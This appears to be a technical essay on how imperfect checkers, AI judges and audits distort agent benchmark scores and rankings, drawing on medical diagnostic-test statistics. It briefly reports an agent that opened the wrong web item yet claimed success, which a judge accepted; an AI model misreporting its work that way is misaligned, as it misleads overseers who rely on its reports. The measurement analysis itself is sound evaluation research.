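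Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes a checker with an index close to zero. τ-bench's scoring function runs the reference solution in the agent's database to work out the expected end state, and it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because the function reads the agent's database first. But Chen's software scored each attempt again after the session, when the database already held the reference solution's end state. It recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 attempts, but replaying the agents' actions on a clean database gave only 2,883. If the replay is right, the faulty check caught at most 126 of 1,437 real failures, a specificity of no more than 9%.

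Correcting the error lowered overall success from 94.3% to 65.5%, and individual agents' scores fell by 24 to 34 points. A weaker agent can lose more points even if the checker's error rate is the same for every agent, because it has more failures for a lenient checker to pass. But the correction also changed which agent came first, which equal error rates can cause only by chance. Chance is a serious possibility here because a checker that passes nearly every attempt leaves very small gaps between agents.

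In the WebArena results of Lù and colleagues, rule-based scoring shrank Claude's leads over other agents by different proportions. Claude led Llama 3.3 by 32.7 points when experts scored the agents and by 12.4 points under the rules, or 38% of the expert-scored lead. Its lead over Qwen2.5-VL fell from 21.8 points to 1.3, or 6%. The samples are small, but the most natural explanation is that the rules rejected a larger share of Claude's successes than of Qwen's.

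### Reversed rankings

A checker whose error rates differ between agents can rank the worse agent first. Suppose the checker never passes a failed attempt, so Sp = 1 and the score is Se·θ. Agent A succeeds in 70% of its attempts but often takes routes that the author of the reference didn't foresee, and the checker passes only 70% of its successes. Agent B succeeds in 62% of its attempts by conventional routes, and the checker passes 90% of its successes. A scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 and B scores 0.90 × 0.62 = 0.56, so A scores about seven points lower even though its true success rate is eight points higher. A scores below B whenever the checker passes less than about 80% (0.56/0.70) of A's successes.

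The closer two agents' true success rates are, the smaller the difference in error rates needed to reverse their ranking. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a company that compares a new version of its product with the old one. The AI judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 for the old version, and the new version raises the true success rate from 63% to 65%. If the judge had the same error rates for both versions, the two-point gain would appear as 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points. If its sensitivity were three points lower for the new version, the measured score would fall by a further 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, and the gain would appear as a loss of 0.25 points. Running more tasks would only make the company more confident in the false conclusion that the new version is worse.

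Lù and colleagues found a reversal of this kind on WebArena. Experts scored GPT-4o higher than Qwen2.5-VL, 42.3% to 33.3%, but the rules scored Qwen higher, 29.5% to 25.6%. These percentages are consistent with 78 attempts per agent, so Qwen's lead under the rules was only three attempts. Still, the rules also scored Qwen higher on WorkArena++ and scored the two agents equally on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images, while experts scored GPT-4o higher on both. The AI judge also scored Qwen higher on WebArena, even though it was too generous there and the rules were too strict.

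A checker can score agents unequally even when its reference is correct. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, while Generalist works on any benchmark. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports that the benchmark scores an attempt only if the conversation formally ends, and that Generalist often sends a closing message and exits without triggering that ending. The benchmark scored 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of Generalist's, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, Generalist trailed by 13 points, but when Liu scored every attempt, Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the two scaffolds tied.

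Most of that rise came from tasks that should leave the database unchanged, which an agent that does nothing also passes. On tasks that require a change, Generalist rose only from 28% to 33%, but the evidence for this rise is firmer because all 23 newly passed attempts contain the required change.

Liu also rescored 800 old τ²-bench attempts after a new release revised the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The revision changed 77 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and reversed the ranking of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only the criteria had changed, so comparing a rescored model with one that still has its old score means comparing results from two different tests.

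Fiedler reports a larger reversal, on exam questions rather than agent tasks. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two AI judges scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind Qwen, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. The stronger judge had a Youden's index of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma.

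Many changes of rank occur because the agents' scores were already close. *UTBoost* (2025), which added tests to SWE-bench to catch more wrong repairs, reports that its corrections changed 24.4% of the rankings on SWE-bench Verified. In one case, an agent lost seven passes and its nearest rival lost three, which turned a lead of 0.8 points into a tie. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines the top 30 agents on the same benchmark. Strengthened tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passing repairs, while neighbouring agents typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. The correction reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that weren't already tied.

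However, removing the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight pairs. The original order of closely ranked agents was mostly noise, so the number of changed ranks is weak evidence of whether a checker favours particular agents. The correction was more informative about larger differences, reducing the number of agents statistically indistinguishable from the leader from 23 to five.

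Errors in two agents' scores can also cancel when the scores are compared. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared Claude and Qwen on 300 web tasks. Measured against the benchmarks' own rewards, one AI judge scored Qwen 6.50 points too low and Claude 5.83 points too low, so its estimate of Claude's lead was only 0.67 points off. Correcting each agent's score separately reduced both errors, but Qwen's score was still 1.52 points too low while Claude's was now 5.37 points too high. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, the estimated lead was 6.89 points off. The benchmark rewards are themselves a doubtful standard, since Claude leads Qwen by 0.67 points under them but by 10.67 points under expert labels of the same attempts.

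### Testing a judge against faulty labels

Errors in the reference can also distort the measured quality of a judge or monitor. Suppose a monitor reads trajectories and flags those in which the agent leaked customer data, so that "positive" means a leak. The monitor's true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. The developer tests it against labels whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

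Of 1,000 trajectories, 300 contain a leak. The labels correctly mark 270 of these as leaks, but they also mark 70 of the 700 clean trajectories, for a total of 340. If the monitor's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors, it flags 80% of the 270 real leaks (216) and 20% of the 70 mislabeled clean trajectories (14). The developer therefore reports a sensitivity of 68% (230 of 340).

Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls a figure like this "apparent" sensitivity. Let π be the share of trajectories with a leak, and let the subscripts M and L stand for the monitor and the labels. Then

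apparent Se = [π·Se_L·Se_M + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_L)(1 − Sp_M)] / [π·Se_L + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_L)].

The numerator relies on conditional independence, the assumption that once the truth about a trajectory is fixed, the label's error says nothing about the monitor's. The result depends heavily on how common leaks are:

| Per 1,000 trajectories | 300 leaks | 50 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real leaks labelled "leak" | 270 | 45 |
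| Clean trajectories labelled "leak" | 70 | 95 |
| Monitor flags, among those labelled "leak" | 216 + 14 | 36 + 19 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 68% | 39% |
| Apparent specificity | 77% | 80% |

With 50 leaks, most of the "leak" labels are wrong, and the monitor appears to miss 61% of leaks when it really misses 20%. Researchers often prefer sensitivity and specificity because neither depends on how common the condition is. Foody (2023) points out in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that this advantage can disappear when the reference is imperfect.

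The analysis by Subtil and colleagues leads to a simpler way to write the loss. If w is the share of positive labels that are wrong, then

apparent Se = Se_M − w·(Se_M + Sp_M − 1).

With 300 leaks, w is 70/340, or 0.21, and the loss is 0.21 × 0.60, or 12 points. Under conditional independence, the apparent sensitivity of any useful monitor is therefore too low whenever the labels contain false positives. Even a perfect monitor would appear to catch only a share 1 − w of the leaks. The labels' false negatives lower apparent specificity in the same way, and the loss is largest when positive cases are common.

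*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this problem for radiology, where hospitals increasingly use language models to turn written reports into labels for testing diagnostic AI. Each simulation had 10,000 cases. When 10% of cases had the disease and the labels had perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity, a perfect diagnostic model appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%. The abstract gives the labels' specificity as 95%, but that would produce an apparent sensitivity of 69%. When 90% of cases had the disease and the labels missed a tenth of them, the model's apparent specificity fell to about 53%.

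Across 5,000 random trials per setting, the measured score was consistently biased downward. This bias follows from the design, because the trials drew the model's errors and the labels' errors independently.

### When the judge and the labels share errors

Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated how much apparent sensitivity could change if the errors were not independent. Their main illustration uses the leak example's numbers (30% positive cases, labels at 90% and a model at 80%), and they report a range from 61.8% to 81.6%. These are the limits for the least and greatest possible overlap between the model's and the labels' verdicts, not a spread of simulated results.

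The published upper limit of 81.6% appears to be a mistake. If the monitor's errors in the leak example overlap as much as possible with the label errors, it flags 240 of the 270 correctly labelled leaks and all 70 clean trajectories wrongly labelled as leaks. The paper's own formula then gives 310 of 340, or 91%. The published figure instead divides 310 by 380, the number of cases that the model classifies as positive. A monitor that catches 80% of leaks could therefore appear to catch anywhere from 62% to 91%, depending only on how often its errors match those in the labels.

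In the equation of Subtil and colleagues, shared errors add the term

[π·ξ + (1 − π)·ε] / P(labelled positive),

where ξ is the covariance between the monitor's and the labels' verdicts among real leaks, and ε is the covariance among clean trajectories. Both are zero under conditional independence. In the best case above they are both 0.08, which adds 0.08/0.34, or 24 points, to the 68%.

Shared errors can inflate measured sensitivity even when the labels contain no false positives. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example with a reference test that finds only half of the infected patients but never mislabels a healthy one. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have 80% if its errors are independent of the reference's, but 96% if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients. The calculation includes only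 the infected patients the reference detects, whose infections tend to be easier for both tests to detect.

This probably happened with a widely used rapid test for COVID-19. Its final authorization study compared it with a laboratory PCR test and found that it missed 15.4% of infections. But PCR also misses some infections. Assuming that PCR catches 90% of them and never gives a false positive, Obradović estimated that the rapid test really missed between 20% and 23.9%. He also assumed that when PCR gets a patient wrong, the rapid test is more likely than not to make the same mistake, which he considers plausible for tests that use similar samples.

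AI judges have similar reasons to agree on a wrong answer. In one trajectory described by Lù and colleagues, the user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the GPT-4o judge accepted this claim. If another language model had labelled the trajectory from the same text, it might well have made the same mistake, and the judge's wrong verdict would have been scored as correct. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) provides some direct evidence that errors can be correlated. For juries made up of the same AI judge, predictions that assumed independent errors missed the jury's actual accuracy by a median of 8 and 9 percentage points on two test sets. Allowing for correlated errors reduced this to less than one point.

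A review of dental AI, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, distinguishes a reference's accuracy from its independence. A reference is independent if whoever set it had no access to the data under test. A CT scan is independent of an ordinary dental X-ray, although it misses about a tenth of the disease that tissue samples reveal. Labels that experts draw from the X-ray are not independent, however careful the experts are. Similarly, checking the database is a more independent way to evaluate an agent than rereading the agent's own account.

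Dependence between a judge's errors and errors in the labels matters most when a developer uses the same labels to choose between two judges. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference often had little effect on the estimated difference between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. A developer would create that situation by using one company's model to write the labels and comparing a judge built on that model with a judge from another company.

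## What audits found, and what selective checking hides

Measuring the error in a score requires rechecking the checker's verdicts more carefully. Four audits published in 2026 did this for well-known agent benchmarks. Two, both by OpenAI, counted defective tasks, and the other two counted wrong verdicts. These counts aren't interchangeable, because a defective task can still produce a correct verdict. For example, an agent that never repairs the fault in the pylint task should fail it, however narrow the tests are. The audits also chose their cases in different ways, which strongly affects what their percentages mean.

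### Two audits of programming tasks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, then keeping 500. By early 2026, progress on these tasks had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged.

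The reviewers found material defects in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%. Of these, 49 had tests that were too narrow, 26 had tests that were too wide, and 7 had other problems. All 82 had passed the screening in 2024. If no agent could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the procedure. An automated filter examined the prompts, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered those 286:

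- In one, AI agents with access to each task's code ran the tests and investigated why models had failed. A researcher read the summaries of several such investigations and made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark.
- In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The engineers found several defects in one task more often than the agent review did. The two reviews differed most on tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) in the agent review. OpenAI summarises the results of the two reviews as roughly 30% of tasks being broken.

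### How models pass broken tasks

Models can pass broken tasks, so scores can exceed 70% even if about 30% of the tasks are broken. The pass rate of the leading models on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers found only 482 tasks that were not broken, so by their count a model with that score must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. By the agent review's count, it must have passed at least 56 of 200.

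Weak tests can let incomplete repairs through, which accounts for some of these passes but can't account for all of them. Even if the model passed every sound task and all 69 tasks whose main flaw, in the engineers' judgment, was weak tests, at least 36 of its passes must have come from tasks they considered broken mainly for another reason, such as overly strict tests or a misleading prompt.

A strict test doesn't reject every solution, though. A model may get the enforced detail right by following the conventions of the surrounding code, or find it in SWE-Bench Pro's added requirements section.

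A model may also have memorized the original repair. To check for this on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem report for some tasks. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini produced the new line of code and the line numbers of the change. Separately, GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible, so the ceiling of 83.6% is not firm.

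On SWE-Bench Pro, the same search found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete repair. Memory probably explains less there, although the search was done no later than February 2026 and doesn't cover newer models. The reviewers may also have mistaken some difficult tasks for broken ones.

### Two audits of verdicts

Vaghasiya and colleagues compared official verdicts with expert judgements on four benchmarks of tool use. Two, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, connect agents to large collections of tools and use AI judges to score the agents. Three experts spent 89 hours reviewing the trajectories of 496 attempts, nearly 11 minutes each, and disagreed with 92 of the verdicts (18.5%).

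Dong and colleagues examined only attempts that a benchmark had marked as failures, taking 150 from public recordings of agents using websites and desktop software. In 16 cases, the agent had succeeded but the checker had rejected its work. In another seven, the task was broken. These 23 wrong verdicts make up 15.3% of the sample. Five other cases remained unclear.

| Audit | Benchmark | Verdicts checked | Wrong | Share |
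|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | τ²-Bench | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| | MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| | BFCL | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| | LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| Dong and colleagues (failures only) | WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| | VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 13.0% |
| | OSWorld | 57 | 10 | 17.5% |
| | WebArena | 23 | 5 | 21.7% |
| | AssistantBench | 23 | 5 | 21.7% |

The differences between benchmarks are large, but many of the samples are small. Finding no errors in 24 WorkArena failures is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, and finding five in 23 on WebArena is compatible with a rate anywhere from 10% to 42%. Dong and colleagues advise against treating these as calibrated rates for each benchmark. The gap between τ²-Bench and LiveMCPBench is too wide to be chance alone, but the models may account for part of it, because the τ²-Bench attempts came from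 Kimi K2.6 and those on the other three benchmarks came from MiniMax M2.7.

Equal error rates can also have different causes. In all five errors on WebArena, the checker rejected acceptable work. AssistantBench has agents answer questions by searching the live web, and all five of its errors came from tasks broken by obstacles such as dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls. A better answer-matching rule would therefore help only with the WebArena errors.

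The share of wrong verdicts also isn't enough to calculate the error in the score, because false negatives and false positives offset each other. On τ²-Bench, 11 of 112 verdicts (9.8%) were wrong. Eight were false negatives and three were false positives, so the official score was too low by five attempts, or 4.5 percentage points. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't give this split for the other three benchmarks, so the 81 errors there could have raised the scores, lowered them or left them almost unchanged.

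### Verification bias

Medical researchers often know the true diagnosis of only some of their patients. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (2008), gives prostate cancer screening as a typical example. The screening test measures PSA, a protein in the blood, and doctors recommend a biopsy only when the PSA level exceeds a threshold. The biopsies reveal which men with high levels have cancer, but hardly anyone knows how many men with low levels have it. Evaluating the test using only the men who had biopsies leads to what Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call work-up or verification bias.

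The hotel checker shows how large this bias can be. It passed 110 attempts, including 102 real successes, and failed 90, including 18 real successes. Suppose reviewers recheck all 90 failures but only a representative half of the passes. They see 18 + 51 = 69 real successes and 72 + 4 = 76 real failures. Based on these cases alone, the checker's sensitivity appears to be 51/69, or 74%, when it is actually 85%, and its specificity appears to be 72/76, or 95%, when it is actually 90%. The reviewers judged every case correctly, but their sample contains too many of the attempts that the checker failed.

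Counting each rechecked pass twice restores the original table. Begg and Greenes proposed this kind of correction for medical tests. It assumes that the choice of cases to verify depended only on the test result. It becomes unreliable when reviewers find very few errors in the group they sampled thinly, the weakness the simulation study examined. If reviewers recheck 40 of 800 passes, each false positive they find counts as 20, so finding two instead of one raises the estimate from 20 to 40.

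OpenAI's February audit checked the tasks that o3 often failed. If its reviewers were right that 82 of them are defective, at least 16.4% of all 500 tasks are defective. The audit provides much less evidence about the other 362. Since o3 solved them consistently, few can have tests that reject most good solutions. But a task may be easy because its tests are weak, and checking often-failed tasks is a poor way to find weak tests. The strengthened tests described in the previous section rejected more than a tenth of each leading agent's passing repairs, so many of the easy tasks probably have weak tests.

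Reviewers in the July audit did not look more deeply at the 445 tasks that the filter left unflagged, so the estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken counts all 445 as sound. Reviewers confirmed 70% or 87% of the filter's flags, depending on the method, but those rates don't measure how many defects it missed. The filter relied partly on records of models' failures, which gave it less evidence about tasks that accept bad solutions, since those tasks produce fewer failures. Reviewing 60 randomly chosen unflagged tasks would have given a useful estimate of how many of the 445 were broken. If all 60 had been sound, the total would very likely be below about 22.

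### From wrong failures to sensitivity

The audit by Dong and colleagues gives the share of recorded failures that were really successes, and converting this into the checker's sensitivity requires the benchmark's score. Let p be the share of attempts that the checker passed, f the share of its failures that were really successes, and a the share of its passes that were right. Then

Se = p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)·f].

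This is the same reweighting that Begg and Greenes proposed, written as a formula. The audit gives f = 16/150 = 10.7%. The broken tasks don't count here, because the agents didn't complete them. Since the audit looked at no passes, a is unknown. Assuming that every pass was right, f = 10.7% leads to very different sensitivities:

| Observed score | Successes wrongly failed, per 100 attempts | Sensitivity |
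|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.5 | 70% |
| 50% | 5.3 | 90% |
| 80% | 2.1 | 97% |

If a tenth of the passes were wrong, the sensitivities would be 68%, 89% and 97%, so the assumption about passes has little effect on sensitivity here. But specificity can't be estimated without knowing how many passes were wrong, and an audit of failures alone doesn't measure that.

The formula also explains how a checker can miss many real successes even when only a modest share of the failures it records are wrong. The web trajectories in this audit came from AgentRewardBench, where experts found that the official rules passed only 55.9% of real successes. A checker with that sensitivity and no false positives would produce f = 10.7% if it passed about one attempt in eight.

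The share of recorded failures that are actually successes rises as agents improve, even if the checker stays the same. If a checker passes 90% of real successes and no real failures, 2.4% of the recorded failures are wrong for an agent that succeeds in 20% of its attempts. The share rises to 29% at a true success rate of 80%, and to 66% at 95%, because a better agent has fewer genuine failures and more successes that the checker can wrongly reject. This effect probably explains part of the 59.4% in the February audit, because o3 had already solved most of the sound tasks. A similar audit with a weaker model would have covered more tasks and found a smaller proportion of them defective.

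### Rechecking only the failures

Using an audit to correct a score by rereading only the failures, and changing the wrongly marked ones to passes, can make the score less accurate. Developers have good reasons to start with the failures, since those are what they want to understand and fix.

Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts and 600 actually succeed, and the checker has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It passes 540 of the successes and 40 of the 400 failures, for a raw score of 580, which is 20 too low. Reviewers then recheck only the 420 recorded failures and make no mistakes. They find the 60 successes that the checker missed, which raises the score to 640. That is 40 too high, because they didn't recheck the attempts that passed.

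False negatives and false positives had partly cancelled out, and the reviewers removed only the false negatives. In general, the raw score is off by the difference between the two counts, and the rechecked score is off by the number of false positives. Rechecking failures therefore brings the score closer to the truth only if there are more than twice as many false negatives as false positives. Here there are 60 false negatives and 40 false positives, so it doesn't help. On τ²-Bench, Vaghasiya and colleagues found eight and three, so it would help a little, changing a score that is five attempts too low into one that is three too high.

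Rechecking only an agent's failures is especially misleading when only one developer does it. If two agents each have 600 real successes but only one developer rereads its agent's failures, that agent scores 640 and the other scores 580, a lead of six points.

Rechecking every agent's failures, however, improves comparisons between them. The rechecked score is (1 − Sp) + Sp·θ, so with a specificity of 90% a true lead of 10 points appears as 9. In the raw scores the lead is multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, so if sensitivity is also 90% it appears as 8. The improvement assumes that the checker is equally lenient towards all agents. Rechecking can therefore help a developer tell which of two agents is better even when it makes both scores less accurate.

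Checking a random sample of the passes solves the problem with moderate extra work. In the example, a sample of 100 of the 580 passes would contain about seven false positives, which implies about 40 among all 580. Subtracting those 40 from 640 gives 600. Sampling adds a standard error of about 13 attempts, or 1.3 points, and the reviewers read 520 trajectories instead of 420.

### The medical dispute over discrepant analysis

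Medicine has a well-known version of this mistake, called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Researchers compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. If the two disagree, they use a third test to decide which is right and change the older test's result accordingly. They assume that both are right whenever the two agree.

Rechecking an agent's failures has the same structure. Agents usually finish by reporting success. If we treat that report as the new test and the checker's verdict as the older one, most recorded failures are disagreements between the two. Reviewers resolve these, but nobody examines the passes, where the two agree.

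The US regulator of medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration, rejects the practice. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition:

| New test | Older test | Patients | With the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 40 | 39 |
| positive | negative | 5 | 5 |
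| negative | positive | 4 | 1 |
| negative | negative | 171 | 6 |

The two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Researchers run a third test, which is always right in this example, on the nine disagreements, and it matches the new test in eight. After the researchers change those eight results, agreement rises to 219 patients, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong in seven of the original 211 agreements, and the researchers never check those with the third test.

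The new test's true sensitivity is 86.3%, since it detects 44 of the 51 patients with the condition. The original comparison gives an estimate of 90.9% (40 of 44). The revised table gives 97.8% (45 of 46), which is further from the true value.

Using a third test to resolve disagreements can only raise agreement or leave it unchanged, however accurate that test is. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise it. On average, a coin flip would settle half of the nine disagreements in the new test's favour and raise agreement to about 98%.

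The practice is still reasonable to defend, partly because the unrevised comparison is biased too. It counts a better test as wrong when that test finds a case the old one missed. In the same example, the new test's specificity is 97.2% in the original table and 100% in the revised one. The true figure is 99.4%, so the revised estimate is closer. Retesting hundreds of patients whose results agree can also be expensive or unpleasant, and most of those results will be right.

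The example is also unfavourable to discrepant analysis. The new test misses 7 of the 51 patients with the condition and the older test misses 11. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only one or two of the same patients, instead of six. At the same error rates, the unrevised sensitivity would then be about 78% and the revised one about 89%, against a true 86.3%, so discrepant analysis would be clearly better than doing nothing.

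The dispute is therefore largely about whether the two tests make the same mistakes, and discrepant analysis provides no evidence about that. The FDA accepts that resolving disagreements with an accurate third test can show which of the two tests is right more often, but not by how much. To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the FDA requires that the third test qualify as a reference standard and that at least some of the cases where the two tests agree be verified too. It recommends, for example, verifying all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then weighting the results to account for the sampling.

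Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also report that discrepant analysis is generally not recommended. They are more cautious than the FDA about versions that also retest a sample of the cases where the first two tests agree, and want further research on whether these versions reduce the bias enough. The difference may be due to the quality of the third test, which they describe as imperfect too.

For agents, the assumption that errors are independent is often hard to defend, because a checker that reads the agent's final message may accept a false report of success, as the GPT-4o judge did in the previous section.

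The audit by Dong and colleagues used a design close to the one the FDA recommends. Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, labelled all 150 failures. People then reviewed the 74 cases on which the judges disagreed about the verdict or the reason for the failure, and a sample of 30 on which they agreed. For the other 46, the judges' shared answer became the final label. Dong and colleagues justified this by saying that people had reviewed every disagreement, but discrepant analysis also assumes that reviewing the disagreements is enough. The sample of 30 is useful because it can test how often shared answers are wrong.

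### Errors in the audits themselves

Auditors make mistakes too. An auditor who wrongly overturns 5% of correct verdicts will report a 5% error rate on a flawless benchmark. The WorkArena audit is somewhat reassuring because it found no errors in 24 verdicts. If its auditors had wrongly overturned a tenth of correct verdicts, they would have had only an 8% chance of that result.

Reviewers disagreed considerably on harder cases. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two groups of people and both AI judges labelled the same 104 failures. Claude labelled eight of the verdicts wrong (7.7%), GPT-5.5 and one human group 14 each, and the other human group 21 (20.2%). Agreement between the two human groups had a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 between people and AI judges. These 104 cases were harder than average because they included every case on which the AI judges disagreed. The published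 margin for the overall 15.3%, from 10.4% to 22.0%, covers only the uncertainty from sampling 150 cases, not the effect of choosing different reviewers.

Reviewers' verdicts also depended on the evidence they were given. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 detected eight wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and Claude detected six instead of ten. An audit based on text logs alone might have made these checkers look much more reliable.

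It is unclear whether experts read all 496 attempts in the tool-use audit or only the flagged ones. Vaghasiya and colleagues say in their methods section that annotators inspected "each flagged instance", but elsewhere they describe all the attempts as expert-reviewed. If the experts read only flagged attempts, 92 is the minimum number of errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues also published the audit in a paper introducing their own benchmark, and the company behind the two programming audits sells models that lose points on defective tasks. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the individual examples hold up well, but audits by people with no stake in the result would be useful.

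The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro assigned overlapping defect categories in only 74% of cases. The engineers could also consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion, so the reviews were not fully independent of the filter. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. If this refers to all 286 tasks, it is unclear why only 249 counted as broken. If it refers to the 200 from the agent review, the engineers confirmed all of those and added 49.

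Audit software can have bugs too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined audits that edit benchmark questions and measure how the scores change. Changing a question's format should not affect the score, but changing its meaning may be expected to. They ran such an audit on two small language models and five safety benchmarks, and recorded the faults they found in their own software.

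Some of these faults produced numbers that looked entirely plausible:

- A program was supposed to relabel the answer options in two benchmarks, but the scoring code never read the new labels. The edit therefore changed nothing in any question, which could pass for a model that is robust to formatting.
- CrowS-Pairs presents pairs of sentences, one of which is more stereotyped. The software treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a score of 99% that seemed to indicate fairness meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype.
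- On one model's answers to TruthfulQA, a pattern-matching rule could read only 44% of the replies and counted the rest as wrong. Edits that changed the style of the replies then changed the score, whether or not they changed the model's answers.

Li and colleagues introduced another fault while repairing an earlier one. Their new scoring code for ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, looked for two labels among the 50 next tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest probabilities under the model. On most questions neither label was among the 50, and the code then chose the more common class. As a result, edits to format or wording had exactly zero effect. They discovered the fault only by inspecting the model's probabilities directly.

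None of the ten model-benchmark combinations met their standard for confirmatory evidence, and none could have, because two of their six checks were still only proposals. Their study is a single case, and they don't claim that its findings apply to other types of audit. But a similar fault has occurred in agent evaluation, where the rescoring software described in the previous section compared agents' work with a database that the reference solution had already changed.

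Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a history of the bugs they found, including how each one appeared in the results, whether a repair introduced it, and how much fixing it changed the main figure. In an agent audit, this history could also list the verdicts that reviewers reversed on a second reading.

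## Correcting a score when the checker's error rates are known

A developer who knows a checker's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the observed score to the true success rate. The two are related by p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·θ. Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by Se + Sp − 1 gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Their paper, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease.

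Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 hotel cancellations, and a checker with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% passes 600 of them. The estimated success rate is (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50/0.75, or 66.7%. An agent that always failed would still get about 100 passes, so real successes account for the other 500. A real success has an 85% chance of passing, compared with 10% for a failure, so each one adds 0.75 passes on average, and it takes about 667 of them to add 500.

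The formula corrects only the total. It doesn't identify which of the 400 rejected attempts were successes, so a developer who wants to fix the agent still has to read them.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

In practice, the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set. Suppose this set contains m₁ real successes and m₀ real failures, and the agent makes n further attempts that only the checker judges. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as approximately

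[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The first term comes from the limited number of attempts, and the other two come from the limited number of labels. With 1,000 attempts and 100 labels of each kind, the hotel estimate has a standard error of 4.0 points. The two label terms make up about three-quarters of the variance, so even a million attempts would reduce the standard error only to 3.4 points.

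Lee and colleagues calculate the confidence interval with a method that Lang and Reiczigel developed for disease surveys. It adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set, so that a small set can't give an error rate of exactly zero. It also adds about two passes and two failures to the agent's results and shifts the interval's centre slightly. In the hotel example, the interval runs from 59% to 75%. An ordinary interval around the raw score would run from 57% to 63%, which is narrower but excludes the corrected estimate of 66.7%.

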